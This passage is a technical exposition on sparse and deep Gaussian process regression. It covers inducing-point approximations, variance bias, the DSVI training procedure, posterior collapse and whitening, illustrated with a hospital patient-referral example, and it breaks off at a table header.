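An idealised example shows how large the two effects can be. Suppose a hospital's patients fall into many groups of 100, with identical test results within each group and a kernel value of zero between groups. The true kernel variance is 1, the true noise variance is 0.01, and 95% of the groups have an inducing point. If the kernel variance stays at 1, the average bound is highest at a noise variance of about $0.01+2\times0.05=0.11$. The factor of 2 arises because each patient in the uncovered 5% contributes about 1 through their outcome, which the approximation can only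 model as noise, and another 1 through the trace term.

Practitioners normally fit the kernel variance as well, and reducing it is another way to shrink the trace term. Maximising the average bound then gives:

| Fit | Noise variance | Kernel variance |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.01 | 1 |
| Kernel variance held at 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Both fitted | 0.066 | 0.11 |
| Both fitted, tighter bound of Titsias (2025) | 0.063 | 0.20 |

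In the third row, a patient from an entirely new group gets a predictive variance of about 0.17, although the expected squared error is 1.01. A rule that refers patients when the variance exceeds 0.5 would never refer anyone. More than a third of the reported variance is also labelled "aleatoric", even though 100 patients per group are enough to determine the function almost exactly. The model treats uncertainty about 5% of the groups as noise that applies to every patient.

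The last row uses a remedy from Titsias, who lets the function values at the training inputs vary less, given $u$, than they do under the prior. The trace term then becomes

$$-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(1+\frac{r(x_i)}{\sigma_n^2}\Big),$$

which is never a larger penalty than the original. In the one-observation example it falls from 31.6 to 2.1. *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (2025) relaxes the conditional distribution in the same way and arrives at the same shrinkage factor, $\sigma_n^2/(r(x_i)+\sigma_n^2)$. On several datasets, Titsias found that the new bound reduced the bias in the hyperparameters. It does not repair the variance formula itself. A fully consistent prediction would cost on the order of $n^3$ operations, so Titsias keeps the old one, and with fixed hyperparameters the sparse variance at $x=1$ is still 0.03.

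Poor optimisation can also make the noise estimate too high. Bauer and colleagues fitted 40 inducing points to 7,168 examples with 32 inputs each. From a random start, the fitted noise standard deviation was 1 and the test error 0.98, so the model had explained almost nothing. When they started from another method's solution, both figures fell to 0.21, close to those of an exact Gaussian process fitted to 2,048 of the examples. This solution also had a much better bound, which the optimiser had failed to reach from the random start.

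### How many points are enough

The sum of $r(x_i)$ over the patients, written $t$, also governs the overall quality of the approximation. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that when the outcomes really come from the model,

$$\frac{t}{2\sigma_n^2}\le\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]\le\frac{t}{\sigma_n^2},$$

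where the divergence is from the approximate to the exact posterior. More patients mean more terms in $t$, so a fixed set of inducing points gets worse as the dataset grows, even if the new patients resemble the old ones. A low noise variance makes the requirement stricter.

How fast $M$ must grow depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel and Gaussian inputs in $D$ dimensions, Burt and colleagues showed in 2019 that a number of points proportional to $(\log n)^D$ can make the divergence as small as desired. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, proved that if $M$ grows more slowly, the divergence grows without bound. For a million patients, $(\log n)^D$ is about 14 with one test result per patient, 190 with two and 500,000 with five. The number of points needed is this value times a constant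 that depends on the lengthscale. Real data often need fewer points, because the effective $D$ is smaller if some inputs barely matter or if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface.

Rougher functions need more inducing points. Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness $\nu$, need at most about $n^{2D/(2\nu+D)}\log n$ points with one of the selection methods Burt and colleagues analysed. For the common choice $\nu=5/2$, the exponent is 1/3 with one input dimension but rises to 1 with five, where the bound no longer implies any saving.

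A small divergence does protect the variance. Burt and colleagues proved that if the divergence is at most 0.1, then at every input

$$\left|\frac{v_q(x)}{v(x)}-1\right|<\sqrt{6\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

To guarantee the variance to within 10%, the divergence must therefore be below about 0.0017. For a single layer with Gaussian noise, the modeller can bound the divergence from above by subtracting the ELBO from Titsias's upper bound on the log evidence, which takes no more computation than the ELBO. In the one-observation example with the inducing point at $x=1$, the ELBO is −33.36 and the upper bound is −0.93, so the divergence could be as large as 32.43, far too large to guarantee the variance.

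The comparison is less informative when the bounds are close. Software usually adds a tiny constant, often $10^{-6}$, to the diagonal of $K_u$ to keep the matrix calculations stable, and Burt and colleagues report that this alone typically leaves the bounds a few units apart. The comparison can then reveal a bad approximation but cannot show that every variance is accurate to 10%.

### Whether the intervals cover the truth

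A credible interval from a sparse approximation can differ from the exact one and still contain the true function value as often as it should. *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten, 2022) studies this for inducing variables that are weighted averages of the function rather than its values at points. If the true function is at least as smooth as the prior assumes, slightly enlarged credible regions contain it with probability approaching one, however few inducing variables the model uses, though too few make the regions unnecessarily wide. If the prior is smoother than the true function, coverage can fall to zero.

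They also simulated ordinary inducing points, with 2,500 observations of a rough function. The theory suggested that about 50 inducing variables would be needed. With 30 equally spaced points, the 95% bands were far too wide. With 60, they were much closer to the exact bands, though they still narrowed at each inducing point and widened in between. Every band contained the true function. Data surrounded each inducing point in this simulation, which makes it a more favourable case than the example with a lone observation.

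Nieman and colleagues' guarantee concerns the error averaged over all inputs, so it could hold even if a rare group of patients gets misleading intervals. Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, studied the interval at a single chosen input, which is closer to what a patient needs. Their inducing variables come from the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, which ensures that the sparse variance is never below the exact one. With ordinary inducing points it can be, as the value of 0.03 at $x=1$ shows.

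For a prior based on Brownian motion and enough inducing variables, they proved that a nominal 95% interval covers the truth 99.4% of the time in large samples if the function is smoother than the prior. If it is rougher, there are functions for which coverage tends to zero. Simulations with nominal 90% intervals agreed:

| Setting | Inducing variables | Sparse coverage | Exact coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
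| Function smoother than prior, 1,000 observations | 178 | 98% | 98% |
| Function rougher than prior, 500 observations | 244 | 25% | 25% |

The failure in the second row comes from the kernel, since exact inference fails just as badly, so adding inducing points cannot help. Both papers fix the prior's smoothness in advance, and Travis and Ray warn that guarantees are much harder to obtain when it is learned from the data, as it is in most applications.

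### Which results survive stacking

In a deep model, each layer has its own inducing points, and those of a later layer lie in the space of hidden values. The variance formula applies within each layer, given its input. The predictive variance of a two-layer model therefore has the same three terms as before, with $v_q$ in place of $v$ and $w(h_*)^\top\bar u$ in place of $\mu(h_*)$. The term $r(h_*)$ in $v_q$ measures distance from the inducing points in hidden space, so $r$ is small for an unfamiliar patient if the hidden layer maps that patient close to an inducing point.

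Deep models also put pressure on the noise variance, because with Gaussian noise the deep bound contains the last layer's $v_q(h_i)/(2\sigma_n^2)$, averaged over the hidden values, and hence its own trace term. Bauer and colleagues proved for one layer that an additional inducing point cannot lower the best achievable bound at fixed hyperparameters. This also holds in a deep model when the layer that gains the point has a full covariance $S$, since that layer can always reproduce its old approximation by letting the new inducing values follow the prior conditional on the old ones. A layer restricted to a diagonal $S$ generally cannot do this.

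The closed form for $S$, the upper bound on the evidence, the growth rates for $M$ and the coverage theorems do not carry over to deep models. Their proofs rely on a Gaussian exact posterior and fixed inputs, whereas the inputs to a later layer are random and shift during training. Adding inducing points is also not always safer in a deep model. Popescu and colleagues found that hidden layers with zero means lost variance as the number of inducing points grew.

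### Placing the points and checking their number

Burt and colleagues compared ways of placing inducing points on three standard regression datasets. When there were few points, moving them by gradient ascent on the bound worked best. When more were allowed, a simple greedy rule came close to the exact model with only a few more points than the best alternative. This rule repeatedly adds the training input with the largest $r(x)$, which is the patient about whom the current points provide the least information. Random selection and cluster centres needed far more points. Clustering puts points where there are many patients, which suits the average patient better than a rare group.

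Because $r(x)$ depends on the lengthscales, Burt and colleagues recommend alternating between fitting the hyperparameters and choosing the inducing points again. This is straightforward in the first layer of a deep model. In later layers, the hidden values also change during training, so points chosen early may end up in regions that contain no patient's hidden values.

Memory and computing time limit how large $M$ can be. With a million patients and 1,000 inducing points, the largest matrix in the closed-form method takes 8 gigabytes, and doubling $M$ doubles the memory and roughly quadruples the time. *SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) reduces both by using a fixed, evenly spaced grid and a kernel for which only a few basis functions are active at any input. With a grid of 1,025 points per input dimension, 12 are active. The method's assumptions also affect the variance. Each layer is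 a sum of functions of one input at a time, so a new combination of test results may look familiar if each result is familiar on its own. The method also interpolates the function from its inducing values, which removes $r(x)$, so the learned part has to represent all the uncertainty.

For a deep model, the most direct check is to refit with more inducing points. Bauer and colleagues did this for a single layer on 1,024 simulated examples with four inputs. As they raised $M$ from 16 to 1,024, the fitted noise started too high and fell steadily towards the value from exact inference. A noise estimate that still falls when $M$ doubles suggests that part of the reported noise is structure the model hasn't learned.

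The hospital should compare the following quantities across the fits:

- the fitted noise variance and the kernel variances of every layer;
- the predictive variance, split into its three terms, for a fixed set of patients that includes common cases, rare groups and deliberately unfamiliar inputs;
- the list of patients whom the chosen threshold would refer.

Doubling $M$ is better than adding points one at a time. Burt and colleagues caution that the bound may barely change after one extra point and still improve considerably after several well-placed ones. On one dataset with very short lengthscales, their approximation had not converged even with half as many inducing points as observations, and they question whether the method suits such data. Each value of $M$ also needs several runs from different initializations, and a change in the variance counts as an effect of $M$ only if it exceeds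 the spread between those runs.

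## Training with the evidence lower bound, and recognising a failed fit

After the modeller has chosen the layers and the number of inducing points, training fits a distribution over the inducing values of every layer. The standard method is Salimbeni and Deisenroth's doubly stochastic variational inference (DSVI). Its evidence lower bound has a simple form at any depth, but an optimiser can get stuck at a solution that treats all the variation between patients as noise.

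### Deriving the bound

Let $U^l$ be the inducing values of layer $l$ and $Z^l$ its inducing inputs, which lie in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Adding the inducing values to the joint density of the stack gives

$$p(Y,F,U)=\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid f_i^L)\;\prod_{l=1}^L p(F^l\mid U^l,F^{l-1})\,p(U^l).$$

The approximate posterior keeps the model's own conditional distribution in each layer and replaces only the prior on the inducing values, using a Gaussian $q(U^l)$ with mean $\bar u^l$ and covariance $S^l$ for each unit:

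$$q(F,U)=\prod_{l=1}^L p(F^l\mid U^l,F^{l-1})\,q(U^l).$$

The evidence lower bound is the average, under $q$, of the log of the ratio of these two densities:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{\prod_i p(y_i\mid f_i^L)\,\prod_l p(F^l\mid U^l,F^{l-1})\,p(U^l)}{\prod_l p(F^l\mid U^l,F^{l-1})\,q(U^l)}\right].$$

The factors $p(F^l\mid U^l,F^{l-1})$ appear above and below the line, so they cancel in every layer. The large kernel matrices of hidden values that block exact inference disappear with them. What remains is

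$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{q(f_i^L)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid f_i^L)\big]-\sum_{l=1}^L\mathrm{KL}\big(q(U^l)\,\|\,p(U^l)\big).$$

Each KL term is between two Gaussians over the inducing values, so it has a closed form. Computing it requires no average over hidden values, because $p(U^l)$ depends only on the inducing inputs. The cancelled factors still help determine the distribution of $f_i^L$ in the likelihood term. That distribution has no closed form, but it is easy to sample from.

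### One training step

Integrating out the inducing values leaves a Gaussian for each unit's value at an input $h$. With prior mean function $m^l$, its mean and variance are

$$\mu^l(h)=m^l(h)+w^l(h)^\top\big(\bar u^l-m^l(Z^l)\big),\qquad v^l(h)=r^l(h)+w^l(h)^\top S^l\,w^l(h),$$

where $w$ and $r$ have the same meaning as in a single layer. A patient's value in one layer depends only on the same patient's values in the layer before, so the computer can sample one patient without considering the rest. A training step goes as follows:

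1. Draw a random minibatch of $B$ patients.
2. Start each patient at $\hat h^0=x_i$. In each layer, draw a standard Gaussian number $\epsilon$ for every unit and compute $\hat h^l=\mu^l(\hat h^{l-1})+\epsilon\sqrt{v^l(\hat h^{l-1})}$.
3. Average the log-likelihood over the minibatch and multiply by $n$.
4. Subtract one KL term per layer.
5. Differentiate the result, and update the means, covariances, inducing inputs, kernel hyperparameters and noise variance.

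The formula in step 2 is called reparameterisation. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, which does not depend on the parameters, so derivatives can pass through $\mu^l$ and $v^l$ to every earlier layer. The method is "doubly stochastic" because it samples both patients and hidden values. Neither kind of sampling biases the estimate of the bound or its gradient, and one sample of the hidden values per patient is usually enough for training.

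With Gaussian noise, the average over the last layer is exact, so sampling can stop one layer earlier. Suppose a patient's hidden value has mean 0.4 and variance 0.04, and the draw is $\epsilon=1.5$. The sampled hidden value is $0.4+1.5\times0.2=0.7$. If the last layer has mean 0.9 and variance 0.05 there, the outcome is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, this patient contributes

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\times0.1)-\frac{(1-0.9)^2}{2\times0.1}-\frac{0.05}{2\times0.1}\approx-0.07.$$

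A training step takes on the order of $BM^2$ operations per unit, where $B$ is the number of patients per batch and $M$ the number of inducing points. Meng and Zhang (2024), in *Amortized Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, emphasise the further $M^3$ operations for inverting the kernel matrix of the inducing points. With 10,000 patients per batch and 100 inducing points, the $BM^2$ part is 100 times larger. Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017) timed training steps on a Tesla K80 graphics processor with the same batch size, 100 inducing points and one unit per layer. Each step took 0.030 seconds with two layers and 0.069 seconds with five. A single layer with 500 inducing points took 0.11 seconds. At 0.069 seconds per step, the five-layer model would take about 23 minutes to complete the 20,000 steps they used for small and medium datasets.

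### Predictions as a mixture of Gaussians

To predict for a new patient, the computer samples the hidden layers $T$ times and averages the resulting Gaussians:

$$q(f_*^L)\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal N\big(f_*^L\mid\mu^L(\hat h_t),\,v^L(\hat h_t)\big).$$

The three terms of the predictive variance are then the average of the $v^L(\hat h_t)$, the variance of the means $\mu^L(\hat h_t)$ and the noise variance.

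With too few samples, the hospital could refer a patient near the threshold in one run and not in the next. If most of the variance comes from the spread of the means, and that spread is roughly Gaussian, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 14% with 100 samples and about 1.4% with 10,000.

The mixture can also have two peaks. If half the samples predict 0 and half predict 4, outcomes near the mean of 2 may have very low probability under the model. The variance is still the expected squared error of predicting 2, but an interval that assumes a Gaussian distribution would misrepresent where outcomes are likely to fall.

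### What DSVI keeps and what it assumes away

DSVI keeps the nonlinear model exactly as specified, given the inducing values. The last layer takes sampled hidden values as inputs, so uncertainty about them carries through to the prediction, which need not be Gaussian. The earlier method of Damianou and Lawrence treated each layer's inputs as independent of the previous layer's outputs. Salimbeni and Deisenroth found that optimising that older objective tended to make layers inactive by shrinking their signal to nothing relative to the noise.

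But $q(U^1)$, $q(U^2)$ and so on are still independent of one another, and so are the different units within a layer. If the data determine only the product of the hidden function's slope and the output function's slope, a steeper hidden function must come with a flatter output function. Independent distributions cannot represent this dependence.

DSVI only partly corrects the underestimated variance of earlier mean-field methods, although *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) presents it as the solution. DSVI removes the independence between hidden values in successive layers, but it is still a mean-field approximation for the inducing values, and the variance can still be too small.

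### How posterior collapse begins

Posterior collapse is a failed fit in which the approximate posterior returns to the prior and the noise variance accounts for the variation in the data. It differs from layer collapse, in which hidden layers become nearly deterministic. If the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, a collapsed model predicts about 0 for every patient, with a variance of about 1, so the hospital refers either every patient or none, depending on the threshold. Checking coverage averaged over all patients can miss this failure, because if the outcomes are roughly Gaussian, about 95% of them still fall inside the model's 95% intervals.

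Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues trace the problem to the usual starting values. Software commonly sets the variational means to zero and the hidden layers' covariances to $10^{-5}$ times the identity. If the prior means of those layers are also zero, $\mu^l(h)=0$ for every input, and the hidden values start close to zero. The last layer therefore receives nearly the same input for every patient.

The gradient shows why this is hard to escape. At the start, the likelihood term's gradient with respect to the last layer's variational mean is

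$$\frac1{\sigma_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,w^L(h_i).$$

If every $h_i$ is zero, this equals $w^L(0)\sum_i y_i/\sigma_n^2$, which is zero because standardised outcomes sum to zero. All patients share the same input to the last layer, so the upward pull from high outcomes cancels the downward pull from low ones. The hidden layers get no useful signal either, because the last layer's mean is flat, so changing a patient's hidden value would not change the prediction.

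The noise variance, however, can improve the bound immediately. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives its best value,

$$\sigma_n^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(y_i-\mathbb E[f_i^L]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[f_i^L]\Big],$$

which is at least 1 if every prediction is zero. Ignoring the function's variance, each patient contributes −9.42 to the bound when the noise variance is 0.05 and −1.42 when it is 1. The data gradients are also divided by the noise variance, so they are now 20 times weaker, while the KL terms pull as strongly as before towards the prior.

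The collapsed solution is usually a poor local optimum. A model that fitted perfectly with a noise variance of 0.05 would contribute 0.08 per patient to the bound before the KL terms. With 300 patients, it would have a better bound than the collapsed model if its KL terms totalled less than about 450. With very few patients or very noisy outcomes, the constant prediction can have the better bound, and then different starting values would not help.

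In practice the hidden values are not exactly zero, so some signal gets through. The model collapses if the noise estimate grows before the hidden layers separate the patients. A model that predicts a yes-or-no diagnosis has no noise variance to inflate, but Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues expect that a classifier with few classes could still settle on constant predictions or take a long time to leave them.

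### Why linear means help

With linear means, a hidden layer starts by passing on its input, or a projection of it, so the last layer can tell patients apart and the gradient contributions from patients with different outcomes no longer cancel. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues also point to the starting variance. When the last layer's covariance is small too, its variance near an inducing input is almost zero, so a prediction of 0 for an outcome of 1.2 has a very low likelihood. The kernel hyperparameters cannot correct this while the variational mean is zero, because their gradients at that point are then zero. Moving the variational mean is the most effective correction, and it starts the actual fit.

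To test this explanation, they replaced the last layer with a single-layer sparse Gaussian process and updated its mean, covariance and noise in turn. The noise estimate stayed higher and the other parameters ended close to the prior when every input was zero, but not when they used the real inputs.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth instead justified linear means by the degenerate priors that Duvenaud and colleagues had found in deep zero-mean stacks. Newer evidence suggests that these priors are not the main reason training fails. People use linear means even in two-layer models, which are much shallower than the stacks with the worst degeneracy, and Damianou and Lawrence used another method to train five-layer models with zero means. Stronger evidence is that changing only the starting values can rescue a zero-mean model, even though its prior stays the same. Training can also fail with linear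 means. A ten-layer model with linear means and 20 inducing points nearly collapsed when its kernel variances started at 1, but fitted well when they started at 0.1.

The zero-mean prior can still be a problem, because in a narrow stack it strongly correlates the outputs of distant inputs, however training starts. The new experiments use held-out data from the same datasets, so they do not test predictions for unfamiliar patients. A modeller may have good reason to prefer linear means for those patients even if a zero-mean model trains well.

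### Starting a zero-mean model differently

As a remedy, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues propose keeping the zero prior means but starting the hidden layers near the identity function. They initialise the variational mean of each hidden unit so that the layer returns each inducing input unchanged, or its projection if the layer has fewer units than inputs. This changes where the optimiser starts but leaves the prior and the family of approximate posteriors the same.

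The match is exact only at the inducing inputs. For example, if a hidden unit has a lengthscale of 1 and inducing inputs at −1, 0 and 1, a patient at $x=1$ starts with a hidden mean of 1, and a patient at $x=0.5$ starts with 0.65. A patient at $x=5$ starts with nearly the full prior variance, but its hidden mean of 0.0004 places it among the ordinary patients. A linear mean would have placed this patient at 5. Training may change these values, but the hidden mean of a zero-mean layer always returns to zero far from all the inducing inputs.

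A second version also starts the last layer at the observed outcomes. Its inducing inputs must come from the training examples, since only those have outcomes, and its initial lengthscale is chosen by checking errors on held-out data. Its starting predictions are much better, but its KL terms can be very large. On a toy problem with a lengthscale of 0.1, the initial KL was about 773,000, compared with 2,666 for the version that starts the last layer at zero.

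Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues recommend starting with a small noise variance, such as 0.05, and small covariances in every layer. If the model still collapses, they suggest a lower kernel variance or more inducing points. Published descriptions of starting values can be wrong, so the builder should read them from the code. For example, Salimbeni and Deisenroth reported an initial noise variance of 0.01, but their released code used 1.

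The covariances must also be compatible with the kernel. The starting variance cannot exceed the prior variance if $K_u-S$ has no negative eigenvalues. When the kernel variance is 1, $S=I$ meets this condition only if the inducing values are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, $K_u-I$ has a trace of zero and therefore at least one negative eigenvalue. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues incorrectly state that $S=I$ always meets the condition at this kernel variance. In one of their simulations, with 64 inducing points and $S=I$, the first update raised the noise variance to about 17.

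### Whitening

Whitening replaces the correlated inducing values with uncorrelated ones. If $L$ is the triangular Cholesky factor of $K_u$, so that $K_u=LL^\top$, the modeller writes

$$u=m(Z)+L\nu,\qquad p(\nu)=\mathcal N(0,I),$$

and trains the mean $m_\nu$ and covariance $S_\nu$ of $\nu$ instead of those of $u$. The prior on $u$ is unchanged, and the KL term for $M$ inducing points becomes

$$\tfrac12\big(\operatorname{tr}S_\nu+m_\nu^\top m_\nu-M-\log|S_\nu|\big).$$

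After whitening, the KL term no longer depends on the kernel or the inducing inputs. This helps optimisation because the unwhitened term can curve far more sharply in some directions than in others. For example, two inducing points 0.14 lengthscales apart have a prior correlation of 0.99, so their kernel matrix has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. The curvature of the unwhitened KL term with respect to the variational mean is the inverse of these eigenvalues, about 0.5 in one direction and 100 in the other. A step size small enough to be safe in the high-curvature direction makes very slow progress in the other. With whitening, the curvature is 1 in both directions.

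Whitening removes a source of erratic updates that can push a model towards collapse. But it doesn't solve the problem of identical hidden inputs, so a whitened model can still collapse.

It also avoids a problem in some unwhitened code. GPflow, a widely used library, stores the variational mean as a deviation from the prior mean, so a starting value of zero leaves a linear mean intact. The standard unwhitened form in GPyTorch and GPJax stores the mean of the inducing values itself, so a starting value of zero forces the hidden layer's mean to zero at every inducing input. With many inducing inputs, the layer then starts out much like a zero-mean layer, even though it was specified with a linear mean.

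### How often models collapsed

Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues first used a toy problem with one input and a step-shaped function. They trained whitened models with two, three and five layers, using 5, 20 or 100 inducing points at each depth. With zero means and small starting covariances, three of the nine combinations collapsed, all with at least three layers and at most 20 inducing points. When the last layer's covariance started at the identity instead, four collapsed. No model with linear means collapsed with either starting covariance.

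They then trained models on eight regression datasets from the public UCI repository, using 100 inducing points and 20 random training and test splits of each dataset. With zero means and the usual starting values, the whitened five-layer model collapsed in 7 of the 20 splits of Yacht, a dataset on sailing boats, and the unwhitened four-layer model collapsed in all 20. Unwhitened five-layer models collapsed in 13 splits of Boston, a dataset on house prices, and in 6 of Power, a dataset on electricity output. The new starting values prevented collapse in all of these cases.

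A model can also collapse partially. On Kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, no whitened model collapsed fully, but the usual initialisation gave a higher noise variance and a lower KL than the new one. Its average test log-likelihood was also significantly lower, at 1.352 compared with 1.38. A hospital using such a model would treat some learnable differences between patients as irreducible noise.

When training succeeded, the choice of start mattered less, and most differences between models were small relative to the variation between splits. The average ranks by test log-likelihood for whitened models, where 1 is best, were:

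| Inner means | Starting values | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Usual | 2.07 |
| Zero | Hidden layers near the identity, last layer at the outcomes | 2.27 |
| Zero | Hidden layers near the identity | 2.75 |
| Zero | Usual | 2.91 |

Linear means did best overall but ranked last on the Boston dataset. The results don't show whether they led because the linear prior suits these data better or because the new initialisation imitates it imperfectly. On the Energy dataset, initialising the last layer at the outcomes worsened the log-likelihood without a comparable increase in average error, so checking only predictive accuracy would have missed the damage to the uncertainty estimates.

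### What to log during training

The textbook signs of collapse are a KL near zero, a noise variance near the variance of the targets, and near-constant predictions. They do not always appear together. These are five-layer models from the toy problem, where the targets have a variance of about 1 and a constant prediction has a root-mean-square error of about 0.99:

| Inner means and start | Whitened | Learning rate | Total KL | Noise variance | Error |
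|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, usual | Yes | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Zero, usual | No | 0.0001 | 39.8 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Linear, usual | No | 0.01 | 3,310 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Zero, near the identity | No | 0.01 | 92,018 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Zero, near the identity | Yes | 0.01 | 184 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

Only the top row shows all three signs. In the second row, the noise variance looks normal even though the predictions are useless. In the third, the total KL is large even though two layers have collapsed. The fourth row shows that the new starting values cannot make up for unstable unwhitened training at a high learning rate.

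The builder should therefore log the following throughout training:

- **The KL term of each layer.** A layer whose KL stays near zero has learned almost nothing from the data, whatever the total.
- **The noise variance divided by the variance of the targets.** A ratio near 1 suggests collapse. A ratio that rises steadily is an earlier warning, although some successful runs also show a temporary rise at the start.
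- **The spread of the predicted means across patients, and the test error of a constant prediction.** These reveal a useless fit even when the KL and the noise variance look normal.
- **The kernel variance of the last layer.** In a whitened model that has collapsed, shrinking it to zero improves the bound at no cost in KL, as happened on Yacht.

One successful run is weak evidence that a configuration is safe. If 35% of runs collapse, as on Yacht, a single run has a 65% chance of missing the problem, while five independent runs have an 88% chance of including at least one collapse. The hospital should repeat these checks each time it retrains the model, since a configuration that worked before can fail with new data or a new random start.

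## Choosing which dependencies between layers the posterior keeps

A fit that avoids posterior collapse can still give the wrong variance, because DSVI treats the functions in different layers as independent. If the two unknowns with variances of 1 in the earlier example had a correlation of −0.9 rather than 0.9, the best independent fit would still give each a variance of 0.19. But it would now overstate the variance of their sum (0.38 instead of 0.20) and understate the variance of their difference (0.38 instead of 3.8).

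Stacked layers produce correlations like this one. Suppose that each of two layers passes on its input and adds a correction, so that a patient's outcome is

$$y=x+a+b+\varepsilon,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the corrections. If each has a prior variance of 1.9 and the noise variance is 0.211, observing $y$ gives exactly the posterior above. The outcome pins down $a+b$ fairly well, so a larger first correction has to come with a smaller second one. It carries no information about $a-b$, which keeps its prior variance of 3.8.

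Now predict for a new patient. Suppose the first function varies so slowly that the same $a$ still applies, while the second varies so quickly that its correction is a fresh draw from the prior. The true variance is then $1+1.9=2.9$, and the mean-field value is $0.19+1.9=2.09$. Lowering the noise makes the contrast sharper:

| Noise variance | Each correction, true | Each correction, mean-field | Sum, true | Sum, mean-field | New patient, true | New patient, mean-field |
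|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.211 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 2.90 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2.85 | 1.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2.85 | 1.90 |

The mean-field approximation can overstate the variance where the data constrain the model and understate it elsewhere. As the noise vanishes, the approximation makes each layer almost deterministic, although the true posterior still spreads widely over the ways to divide the total correction between the layers.

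The error in the new patient's variance is smaller than the factor of ten for $a-b$ might suggest. Under a squared-exponential kernel, function values never have a negative prior correlation, so the shortfall in this example cannot exceed a third. The example ignores that, in a real deep model, the first correction also shifts the input of the second function.

### Why hidden layers become deterministic

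*Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* (Ustyuzhaninov, Kazlauskaite and colleagues, 2019) argues that this layer collapse is a general consequence of independent layers. The collapse loses what the paper calls compositional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which functions, applied one after another, produced the data.

Their simplest example has three layers, each of which is either $f(x)=x$ or $f(x)=-x$, and data that satisfy $y=x$. Four of the eight combinations fit the data, those with no sign flips or two, so the first two functions determine the third. If an approximate posterior chose each function independently with even odds, half its draws would map $x$ to $-x$. An approximate posterior with independent layers can fit the data on every draw only if it puts all its probability on one combination. When the four combinations are equally likely under the exact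 posterior, the KL divergence of this approximation from it is $\log4\approx1.39$.

The example also shows that allowing correlations is not always enough. Any two of the three signs are independent under the exact posterior, so all their covariances are zero. The dependence exists only among all three, and a joint Gaussian cannot represent it because it is fully specified by its means and covariances.

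For functions that vary continuously, the argument runs through the variance of the output. Let a hidden value have mean $\bar h$ and variance $s$, and let the next layer have posterior mean $\mu(h)$ and variance $v(h)$. For small $s$,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(h)]\approx v(\bar h)+s\Big[\mu'(\bar h)^2+\tfrac12v''(\bar h)\Big].$$

The term with $\mu'$ is the spread of the predicted means, and the term with $v''$ is the change in the average variance. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues omit the factor ½, but both the expansion and the exact derivative in their appendix require it. Their argument depends on the sign of the term, which is the same either way.

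If the bracket is positive, uncertainty in the hidden value adds to the variance of the output. Data with little noise then leave no room for it. The evidence lower bound charges each patient the output variance divided by $2\sigma_n^2$, so training shrinks $s$. In a simplified case where $n$ patients share one hidden value with prior variance $\tau^2$, and the output has slope $g$ there, the best mean-field variance satisfies

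$$\frac1s=\frac1{\tau^2}+\frac{ng^2}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

With a prior variance of 1, a slope of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and 100 patients, the hidden variance $s$ is about 0.0001. The exact posterior can have a much larger hidden variance if the output function can compensate.

The bracket is not always positive. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues give a counterexample with a single inducing point whose value is known to be zero, so the mean is flat. If the hidden value lies more than 0.71 lengthscales from that point, a little uncertainty about it lowers the output variance. With unit kernel settings and a hidden mean at a distance of 2, the output variance is 0.98 if the hidden value is certain but 0.85 if it has a variance of 1. The output variance falls because some of the possible hidden values are close to the inducing point, where the output is well known.

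To exclude such cases, they assume that evenly spaced inducing points cover three lengthscales on either side of the hidden value. As the number of points grows, the most negative value of $v''$ in that interval approaches zero, and hidden uncertainty then raises the output variance unless the output function is nearly flat. The assumption is reasonable for training patients, because inducing points far from the data would fit those patients badly. It may not hold for an unfamiliar patient, whose hidden value may lie where there are no inducing points.

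The other main assumption is low noise. With noisier outcomes, the hidden layers can keep some variance even though they are independent, but Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues interpret this variance as observation noise spread across the layers rather than as uncertainty about the composition.

PCA mean functions prevented the loss of variance that Popescu and colleagues had seen in zero-mean hidden layers, but variance was low in directions perpendicular to the principal components. However, linear mean functions alone do not remove the cause that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues identify, since the corrections $a$ and $b$ collapsed in a model whose layers passed on their inputs.

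### How much variance comes back when layers are linked

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues measured the collapse in a two-layer model with a squared-exponential and a periodic kernel, fitted to noise-free observations between −1 and 1. They compared DSVI with a scheme that links the layers by using one layer's inducing values as the next layer's inducing inputs.

The linked scheme draws the values after each layer independently and then works out the functions between them. In the sign example, it would draw the values after the first layer, draw the values after the second, and choose a third function that maps these to the observations. Every draw can therefore fit the data, although the intermediate values differ from draw to draw. These are the averages over ten trials, with standard deviations for the bound:

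| Posterior | Evidence lower bound | Variance of the first layer at x = 0 | Variance of the second layer at x = 0 |
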